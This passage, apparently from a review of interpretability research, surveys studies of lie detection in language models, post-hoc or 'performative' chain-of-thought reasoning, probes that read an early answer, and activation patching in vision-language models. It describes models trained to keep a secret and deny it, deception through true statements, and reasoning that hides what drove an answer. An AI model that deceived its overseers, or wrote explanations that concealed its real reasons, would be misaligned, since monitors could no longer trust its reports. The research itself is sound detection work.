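Cooney and colleagues addressed several of these problems by training 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One kind treats every user as female. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but when asked whether it knows the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. As in the paint test for the banana, the belief shows up in a task where the model has no reason to hide it. On new tasks where gender mattered, models with a gender secret acted on it 60% of the time if they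 were trained from one base model and 78% if they were trained from the other.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy for detecting these lies and prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
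|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75. But the threshold, set on ordinary chats, no longer separated the two well, and an auditor who doesn't know which answers are lies has no obvious way to choose a better threshold.

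Training the behaviour into the model seems to have weakened the "did you lie?" probe. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt produced the same gender secret. The other two methods did poorly even with the prompt, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie.

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, higher than any of these methods. However, Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the secret, which favours a judge that reads it. They describe this as a form of circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a kind of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

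### From lies to explanations

In most of these tests, the model lies about a fact, such as a capital city or the user's gender. An explanation is a claim about why the model gave an answer, which is much harder to label as true or false. Researchers can find out what a model believes about a city by asking it again under neutral conditions, but asking again why it answered "yellow" only produces another explanation. Models can be unreliable about themselves even without pressure to lie. The summary post for Cooney and colleagues' paper *Did you lie?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of questions.

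In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) studied 12 kinds of lie, including false explanations. They trained language models to classify their own responses as lies or not, rather than using activation probes. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed the cases with fuller information.

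To produce false explanations, the researchers used worked examples to teach the model that a star marks the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. When asked how best to record data about fish, the model chose the starred answer, "a graph", and justified it by the need to compare quantities, without mentioning the star. This explanation was labeled a "lie", but even detectors trained on such explanations failed to flag some of them.

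Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a detector may have nothing to find. If the star determined the answer and the model then wrote its explanation from the content of the question, the process that wrote the explanation may never have had access to the star's influence. The model would then have confabulated rather than lied, though its explanation would still be a rationalization. Hopkins and colleagues did not test this inside the model, but it fits their finding that models judged lies better when asked about another AI's transcript than about their own.

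A probe may also detect deception without finding what causes it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on both types of deception and also tried to steer the models. It found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it did not go together.

Explanations can also mislead without containing anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are not false. "I looked at the colour of the fruit" could be such a statement. The model may well have used the blue patches before the association between bananas and yellow determined the answer. If so, even a perfect detector of false statements would not flag the explanation.

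## Probes for when the answer was settled

Some researchers look for rationalization by testing when a model reached its answer. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations before the model writes any reasoning, the answer may already have been settled and the reasoning may not have produced it, though the probe result alone does not prove this.

This inference requires an accurate probe that detects the model's answer itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. The model must also have settled on that answer, so that reasoning toward a different one would not have changed it. Even then, the written reasons might be the ones that produced the early answer, which would make the explanation accurate even though it was written afterward.

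### Answers readable before the reasoning

*MicroLens* (2026) gives a simple example from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The prompt asks a question whose answer is Canberra and tells the model to think step by step. At the question mark, the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onwards. The model writes "Australia", the step that leads to the answer, only afterwards, in its reasoning. The activation at the question mark cannot contain anything from that reasoning, because the model had not yet written it.

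Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured how often this happens in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They asked five models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) four kinds of yes-or-no question and recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning. Like Marks and Tegmark, they used a difference between two averages as the probe, in this case the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers. They scored each new example by how closely its activation pointed in the direction of that difference. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

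| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The probe was most accurate on tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the probe's AUC for the other four models was only 0.69 to 0.78. These models apparently work out much of the answer to a deduction problem while they write.

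Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers, so the answers mostly didn't depend on the text. Steering the activations along the probe's direction often changed the answer, which suggests that this direction influences the answer and isn't just correlated with it.

The effect was much larger when Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with flawed reasoning that implied the opposite answer. Every model then changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly. The models already had an answer and didn't need reasoning to reach it, but contrary reasoning could still override it.

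### Easy and hard questions

The best-known study of early answers uses much larger models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

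- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

Linear probes on one token did little better than chance, probably because no single token reliably contains the answer. So Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation and classifies the weighted sum.

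On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues summarized this contrast with a "performativity rate", the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the course of the reasoning. They also calculated this rate for forced answers.

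| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this on the hard questions, but GPT-OSS's rate on GPQA is still about half its rate on MMLU.

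The rate measures disclosure, although the word "performative" suggests pretence. A model that favours B and goes through all four options without announcing a favourite will have a high rate, whether or not the review is genuine. Boppana and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that training rewards these models mainly for correct final answers and not for revealing them promptly.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe put more than 90% on its eventual answer throughout. In another example, the model was asked for the output of a line of Python 3. The probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed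 with it. A probe reading of 90% therefore did not guarantee that the model had finished deciding.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realization. On MMLU, these made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, and 4.5% in other responses. They take this as a sign that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. The difference is moderate, though, and depending on the model and the questions, a written reconsideration might follow a shift in the probe's prediction, precede one, or have no clear relation to it.

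Finally, they used the probe to stop the reasoning early. At a 95% confidence threshold, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and skipped 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and skipped 50% of the tokens. (The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy.) Most of the skipped text evidently made no difference to the answer. Some of it may have, because the lost accuracy must come either from corrections the model never got to make or from answers the probe misread.

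### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence *p* in whatever answer it then gave. The commitment boundary is the sentence *i* with the largest rise:

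*rise at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁*

If the confidence is 0.20 before the first sentence and then 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the third sentence.

In 3,119 responses from gpt-oss-20b to mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards. This suggests that the model settled suddenly, which the definition alone does not show, because any sequence of numbers has a largest rise. Where the boundary fell depended mostly on the model. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

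For these results, Scalena and colleagues kept only responses where the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. In these cases, the model needed the reasoning up to the boundary. Before the boundary, models also sometimes held a different answer with some confidence and then abandoned it. Only the text after the boundary could be for show, and Scalena and colleagues call it "epiphenomenal" because it appears to have no effect on the answer.

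To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes up to the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

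The comparison is uneven, however. When Scalena and colleagues altered the early part, they removed the rest, so the model had only damaged reasoning. They left the early part intact when they altered the later part, so the model could still read the original derivation. Even so, the heavier damage to the later part changed 28% of the answers, so the later part could still influence the outcome.

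Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue more directly, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, that the later steps are empty. They applied the logit lens after each reasoning step in nine models and treated a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the text had stated the answer yet, and the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches, 58% were what they call confabulated steps, in which the model kept writing while the probability barely changed. In 314 responses containing such steps, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step.

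That last result is not decisive because Li and colleagues selected steps where the probability barely moved, which excluded any step that changed the answer. Their replacement test is better evidence. Replacing these steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which shows that the models could usually do without them. However, a check that finds no error can also be left out without changing the answer.

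Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning may create an answer it didn't yet have. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) stopped two reasoning models at the same points and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers were apparently placeholders that the models gave because they had to answer.

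A model can give the same answer repeatedly when forced to answer early, even though it hasn't settled on that answer. In one mathematics problem, a model answered 37 ten times in a row when forced to answer, then reached the correct answer, 46, when left to continue. In 736 of 1,500 responses from this model, the forced answers agreed at some point on an answer that the model later abandoned, and 84.2% of those responses ended with the correct answer.

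Scalena and colleagues' boundary is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses both confidence and the answer, and they locate it after seeing the whole response. Mo and colleagues also found that confidence was the better signal. One method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer used 28% fewer tokens and lost as little as 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. But Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added phrase may make a model commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

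### Detecting motivated reasoning

None of these studies identifies what produced the early answer. The hint test does, because the researcher supplies the cause. Mirtaheri and Belkin combined this test with probes. In motivated cases the model switches to the hinted option, in resistant cases it keeps a different one, and in aligned cases it would have chosen the hinted option anyway.

The study tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was a remark that an expert favoured the option, an earlier reply the model had supposedly given, or a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked the option as correct. For the expert and tag hints, the study excluded responses that used the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes had to detect something the responses did not state openly.

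One set of probes used activations from just before the reasoning began to predict whether the answer would be motivated, as opposed to aligned or resistant, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin then compared probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the whole response and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. They left out the resistant cases, which are easy to recognize because the answer differs from the hint. Probes on activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

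The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, got only instructions and a description of the hint. A stronger or specially trained monitor might narrow the gap.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and returned to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. The probe read only the activation at the current token, while attention heads could still reach the hint in the prompt at any time, so the drop in accuracy does not mean that the model had lost the hint.

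### What these probes may be reading

When a model gives the hinted answer, the labels "motivated" and "aligned" differ only in whether the hint matches the answer the model gave without it. A probe could therefore separate the two cases by detecting whether the hint disagrees with the model's own preference, without any information about how the model goes on to write its reasoning. Cox and colleagues' results suggest that this preference is often readable at this stage.

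An invented example shows how far disagreement alone could take a probe. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions with four options each and gives a hint towards every option in turn, which makes 400 prompts. In 100 of them the hint matches the model's own answer, so these cases are aligned. In the other 300, suppose the model switches 120 times (motivated) and keeps its answer 180 times (resistant). A probe that detects only disagreement scores every motivated case above every aligned one but cannot tell it from a resistant one. Its AUC for picking out the motivated cases is:

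*(100 × 1 + 180 × 0.5) / 280 ≈ 0.68*

That is already within the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin report. Without the resistant cases, as in the comparison with GPT-5-nano, the same probe scores a perfect 1. To do better on the wider task, a probe must also predict whether the model will switch, which it might be able to do from the model's uncertainty about the question alone.

Such a probe could still be useful for flagging answers that a hint is likely to change, but it would not show that the model had settled on its answer before arguing for it. A hint towards B may instead lead a model to take B more seriously and reason its way there. Both cases would count as motivated, but in the second the reasoning helped produce the answer, so the explanation would be better described as incomplete than as a rationalization.

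The hint-recovery results support the same conclusion. For Qwen and Gemma, probes at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy in every setting, and accuracy stayed high when the model had not followed the hint. The models therefore encoded the hint whether or not it decided the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features have any causal role.

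An accurate probe at the end of the reasoning is poor evidence about what the model had decided earlier, because the activations there may contain information copied from the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about a model that can decline to act. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted the model's decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end, the AUC was 0.976.

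There is also little evidence of a general signal for rationalization. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) trained probes on reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The probes worked for wrong answers on Llama-3.1-8B and for right answers on Qwen-2.5-7B, but no common direction worked for both kinds of answer. They also made artificial examples by telling models to choose an answer first and then justify it, but probes trained on these failed on the cases that people had labelled. Probes trained on answers changed by a hint transferred in some settings, depending on the model and the source of the examples. This supports Mirtaheri and Belkin's choice of hints over instructions, but a probe that works on hinted answers may still miss other rationalizations.

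### The next word or the final answer

A probe for the final answer can also pick up words that the model is about to write. Suppose a model is solving a puzzle about who owns a key and is about to write "Could it be Anna?" Its activations must contain the information needed to produce "Anna". If Anna is also the final answer, the probe's correct prediction may reflect only the upcoming word, even if the model hasn't decided yet.

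Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested separately whether a probe could predict the candidate about to appear and whether it could predict the final answer. In responses to an artificial reasoning task that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the activation just before the first mention of a wrong candidate. They then trained the same kind of probe twice on these activations, once for each target. The two targets always differ at these positions.

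For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221. Guessing would give 0.234 and 0.186. (The first baseline is higher because the next candidate is always a wrong one, which leaves fewer possibilities.) Han and colleagues measure the gap after subtracting the baselines:

*(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70*

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240. In Qwen's concluding passages, probe accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. A researcher who tested only the last position would have found what looked like a settled decision.

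A weak probe could also miss an answer that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen from 0.221 to 0.317, so the probe could detect a fairly faint signal of that kind. The model might still store its answer in another format. In an exploratory test, they replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The activation at these positions seems to affect the next name far more than the final answer.

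The result reversed when Han and colleagues used a setup closer to Boppana and colleagues'. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, let it reason at length, and used an attention probe that could read everything up to the current position. The probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next option mentioned. The gain for the final answer was already 0.402 before the model had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was tracking the answer the model would give rather than the correct answer.

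This makes it less likely that the early answers Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU were only words about to appear. The two settings differ in model, task, positions and probe, so the reason the order reversed is unknown. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and task separately, but some of their probes failed to train. Until someone succeeds in separating them, a claim that a probe has found an early decision needs a second probe for the next candidate at the same position.

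By the end of its reasoning, a model that follows a hint is about to write the hinted letter, which makes the letter easy for a probe to recover. This can explain at most part of the rise in hint recovery at that point, because in the control the hint remained recoverable when the model chose another option.

### An early answer that the model later checks

Even when a probe can decode the final answer, the model may not have a stable preference for it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in three training stages of Olmo-3-7B. Probes could recover information about the carries before the reasoning began, and the models could often give the correct sum immediately. But when Dalton interrupted the reasoning to ask for the sum, accuracy fell sharply after the first steps and recovered only near the end.

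Dalton counted an answer as stable from the point where it stayed correct at every later interruption. In any combination of models, at most 18.8% of answers were stable halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% were stable 80% of the way through. The interruptions probably cause some of this instability, since a model stopped in the middle of a column may report a partial result. Still, this is a clear case in which models had the information early but did not consistently give the right answer from then on.

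Reasoning can therefore be useful even when the answer is available from the start. Someone who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 may still multiply it out. The calculation is a real check if a different result would have made her reconsider, even though it usually confirms her answer. Similarly, when a model's text follows an early answer without changing it, the text could be either a successful check or a show. Only a real check would lead the model to reconsider if the reasoning reached a different result.

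Models sometimes change an answer that had seemed settled. DeepSeek-R1 corrected its answer about Python after the probe had reached 90%, and hundreds of the responses that Mo and colleagues studied abandoned an answer that had looked stable. The anachronism results are less reassuring, because the models gave up correct answers for bad arguments. But those results still show that the written reasoning could affect the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was only for show.

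Knowing when the answer was settled also does not show whether the stated reasons are accurate. In the Canberra example, Gemma's layers may have derived Australia from the question and then Canberra from Australia before the model wrote a word. If the model then wrote down those two steps, its explanation came after the answer but was still faithful. If it had reached Canberra through a direct association, the same text would be a rationalization. The logit lens would show "Canberra" at the question mark in both cases.

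When a model settles on an answer early, its written reasoning can mislead readers about how sure it is, even if the reasons it gives are right. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, which would have made the answer seem more open to a reader than the probe suggests it was.

Even when a model settles on its answer late, its explanation may leave out something that influenced the answer. In Bürger and colleagues' experiment on thyroid disease, the model had not settled on a diagnosis in advance. The patient's sex influenced some of the diagnoses, but the model almost never gave it as a reason in its reasoning.

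## Interventions that test whether encoded evidence affects the answer

A probe may find that a model's activations encode blue even though the model answers "yellow", but testing whether the model used that information (claim 2 in the banana example) requires intervening on those activations.

Four studies from 2026 ran such tests on vision-language models and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. One found that the right answer was readable inside the models but had no effect on the output. Another changed most of the models' answers by replacing activations. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which activations each study replaced, at which layer, and with what.

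### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, from the computation. The simplest way is to set the head's output to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero there, so many researchers substitute the head's average output over many inputs. If the answer changes, it depended on that component in that run.

Steering adds something instead. A researcher can subtract the average activation for ordinary pictures from the average for recoloured ones and add the resulting direction *d* during a new run:

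*new activation = old activation + α × d*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. Even if pushing in this direction changes the answer, the model may not rely on that direction without the push.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model produced for another input. For the blue banana, it works like this:

1. Run the model on an ordinary yellow banana, the donor, and store its activations.
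2. Run the model on the blue banana and record the logits.
3. Run it on the blue banana again, but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and chosen tokens with the stored ones. The remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the logits from steps 2 and 3.

A convenient measure is the margin, the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "yellow". The part of the colour's effect that passes through the replaced activations is the indirect effect:

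*indirect effect = margin with the patch − margin without it*

Dividing this by the donor's margin minus the unpatched margin gives the share of the colour's total effect. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Run | "blue" | "yellow" | Margin | Indirect effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue banana | 12.0 | 12.6 | −0.6 | | |
| Yellow banana (donor) | 8.0 | 15.0 | −7.0 | | |
| Blue banana, image tokens patched at layer 12 | 8.7 | 14.8 | −6.1 | −5.5 | 86% |
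| Blue banana, last token patched at layer 12 | 11.9 | 12.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 3% |
| Blue banana, last token patched at layer 26 | 9.0 | 14.4 | −5.4 | −4.8 | 75% |

The model answers "yellow" in all five runs, but the margins show that the blue moved it 6.4 logits towards the right answer, leaving it 0.6 logits short. Counting only changed answers would miss this effect. The margins also show that the information was still at the image tokens at layer 12, and that by layer 26 most of it had reached the last token, where the model chooses its answer.

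These patches remove the information that the banana is blue, so they test whether the replaced activations were necessary for the margin. Patching in the other direction, from the blue-banana run into the yellow-banana run, tests whether those activations are sufficient to raise "blue". The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads each carry the colour to the last token and either one is enough, removing one head changes nothing, but inserting either head's output into the yellow-banana run has the full effect. If the later layers respond only when both heads carry the colour, removing either head eliminates the effect, and inserting the output of only one has no effect.

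### Erasing what a probe can read

Erasure is a kind of ablation that aims to remove one property from an activation and leave the rest alone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the component of each activation that the probe relied on. They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. For a single direction *v* of length one, the removal is:

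*new h = h − (h · v) v*

If *h* is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the product *h · v* is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6*v* from *h* gives the new activation (1.44, −1.08). After this step, every activation's product with *v* is zero, so a probe that reads only this direction can no longer distinguish them.

Elazar and colleagues then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions. This is direct evidence that a model can encode information without using it for a given task.

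Erasure can remove too little or too much. A linear method removes only what linear probes can read, so the model's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still recover the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that a probe also relies on features that are merely correlated with the property, and that erasure then deletes those features too. If a colour probe relies partly on the fruit's shape, erasing "colour" also damages the information about shape, and that damage may change the answer. Repeated removal can also take out many directions. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, limits this damage by computing the smallest change that stops every linear probe from reading the property.

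Random directions are the usual control. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B during text-only tasks. The model's accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points at following a described route but rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. In a further test, removing directions that took away as much of the activation as the real one did not selectively harm spatial tasks either.

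Zhang and colleagues also studied two models that can both interpret and generate images. Probes could read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing that information also damaged unrelated abilities. A researcher who tested only spatial tasks would have wrongly concluded that the models used this information specifically for spatial reasoning.

### Following the evidence through the layers

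In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) report the most detailed patching experiments on prior override. They tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Showing a model a greyscale copy of the same picture usually lowered its margin in favour of the picture's answer. They replaced the original picture's activations with the greyscale copy's, one band of layers at a time, and measured how much of that drop each patch reproduced. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers.

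| Layers patched | Image tokens | Other prompt tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8–11 | 99% | 4% | 1% |
| 12–15 | 93% | 11% | 11% |
| 16–19 | 79% | 13% | 32% |
| 20–23 | 45% | 9% | 71% |
| 24–27 | 19% | 4% | 88% |
| 28–31 | 7% | 3% | 98% |

The top and bottom rows had to come out roughly this way, because everything the model computes about the picture starts from the image tokens and its answer comes from the last token. The informative result is the depth at which the last token overtakes the image tokens, which ranged from 53% to 74% of the way through the network across the eleven models.

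This helps explain a result that seemed to rule out last-token patching for vision-language models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from pictures of objects in their usual colours into runs on recoloured versions, using 100 pictures for each of nine models. Replacing the activations of all tokens shifted 60% to 84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing only the last token's activations, as researchers commonly do with text models, shifted 0% to 1%. They concluded that last-token patching fails on these models because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

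In LLaVA-v1.5, however, they patched layer 12. According to Vankadaru and DuTell's figures for the same model, the last token carries only about a tenth of the effect at layer 12 but most of it at layer 22. The method probably failed because they applied it at too early a layer.

Patching all tokens reveals less than its large effect suggests. Whichever layer is patched, the remaining layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so they must produce the donor's answer. Comparing kinds of token is more useful. Replacing only the text tokens' activations shifted 0% to 2% of answers, while replacing only the image tokens' activations achieved at least 97% of the full effect in seven of the nine models, 81% in InternVL2 and 70% in Qwen2-VL. These last two were among the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched deepest in the network, where some of the information has probably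 left the image tokens.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a patching experiment in which effects appeared only in late layers. The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 197 pairs of pictures from Vo and colleagues' counting test, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Zhou and colleagues patched the last token from the run on the altered picture into the run on the ordinary one, which adds evidence instead of removing it. Patching the early and middle layers hardly changed the margin in favour of the altered count. Patching layer 26 of 36 raised it by an average of 0.067 logits, and patching layer 27 raised it by 0.223. Nearly all of this jump came from the attention step of layer 27, where the last token draws information from other tokens.

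Layer 27 is 75% of the way through the network, close to the 73% at which Vankadaru and DuTell put the crossing in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model of the same family. The late effect shows when the evidence reaches the last token. Zhou and colleagues did not patch the image tokens, where the effect should appear much earlier.

The size of their effect is more informative than its depth. At the end of the last layer, replacing the last token reproduces the donor's output, so the 0.301 logits they measured there is the entire average effect of the altered picture. That effect raises the probability of the altered count relative to the usual one by a factor of only about 1.35. The model counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary pictures but on only 6 of the altered ones. Yet in 49.8% of the cases where it gave the usual count, a probe on an intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability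 above 50%.

These cases nearly fit the description "encoded but not used". However, the probes had multiple layers, and such probes can learn part of a task themselves. The effect may also be large for a few pictures even though the average is small.

### A null result that the design made likely

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models often encode the right answer to a question but still get it wrong. The study tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It counted the right answer as encoded if the logit lens ranked it first at the last token in at least one of a range of middle layers. By this measure, the models encoded the right answer in 74.5%, 91.0% and 68.5% of their errors, respectively.

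Zhang then tried to correct the errors by patching. The donor was a question the model had answered correctly, and each patch replaced a single position, either the first token, the last image token or the last text token. The table shows the best result at any layer and position.

| Model | Errors corrected | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
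| InternVL3-8B | 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

The confidence limits show how large the true rate could be. If a patch corrected 7.1% of errors, 50 failures in a row would still occur in about one in 40 experiments. Zhang had set 5% as the threshold for an effect. The observed rates are below that threshold, but the true rates could still be somewhat above it.

The choice of donor is a more serious problem. Zhang used only pairs of questions with different correct answers. Suppose there is a chair in the picture and the model wrongly says "no". The donor must then be a question that the model correctly answered "no". The patch therefore inserts activations that lead to "no" into a run that already ends in "no". Even if it transferred the donor's answer perfectly, the error would remain.

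Zhang chose this rule so that a donor could not simply imprint the right answer. The concern is reasonable, but with only two possible answers, the rule also removed the donors most likely to produce a correction. The choice of layers doesn't explain the null result. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tested layers extended to layer 24, where patching the last token has a large effect in Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments.

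The middle layers may also not have encoded the right answer in any useful sense. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured the correct "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured the correct "no" in less than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce this pattern.

Another of Zhang's experiments fits this interpretation. Adding the logit lens reading from layer 12 to LLaVA's final logits corrected most errors in which the model said "no": 122 of the 142 where the right answer had been readable, and 6 of the 7 where it had not. It corrected none of the 51 errors in which the model said "yes". A constant push towards "yes" would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the middle layers also favour "yes" when the model correctly answers "no".

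### Comparing the four designs

| Study | Donor → receiver | Activations replaced | Layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vankadaru and DuTell | Greyscale copy → original picture | Image tokens, other prompt tokens or last token | All, in bands | Share of the change in margin |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Usual colour → altered colour | All tokens, image tokens, text tokens or last token | One per model, mostly near the middle | Changed answers |
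| Zhou and colleagues | Altered count → usual count | Last token | Each layer in turn | Change in margin |
| Zhang | Question with the opposite answer → wrongly answered question | First token, last image token or last text token | A range of middle layers | Corrected answers |

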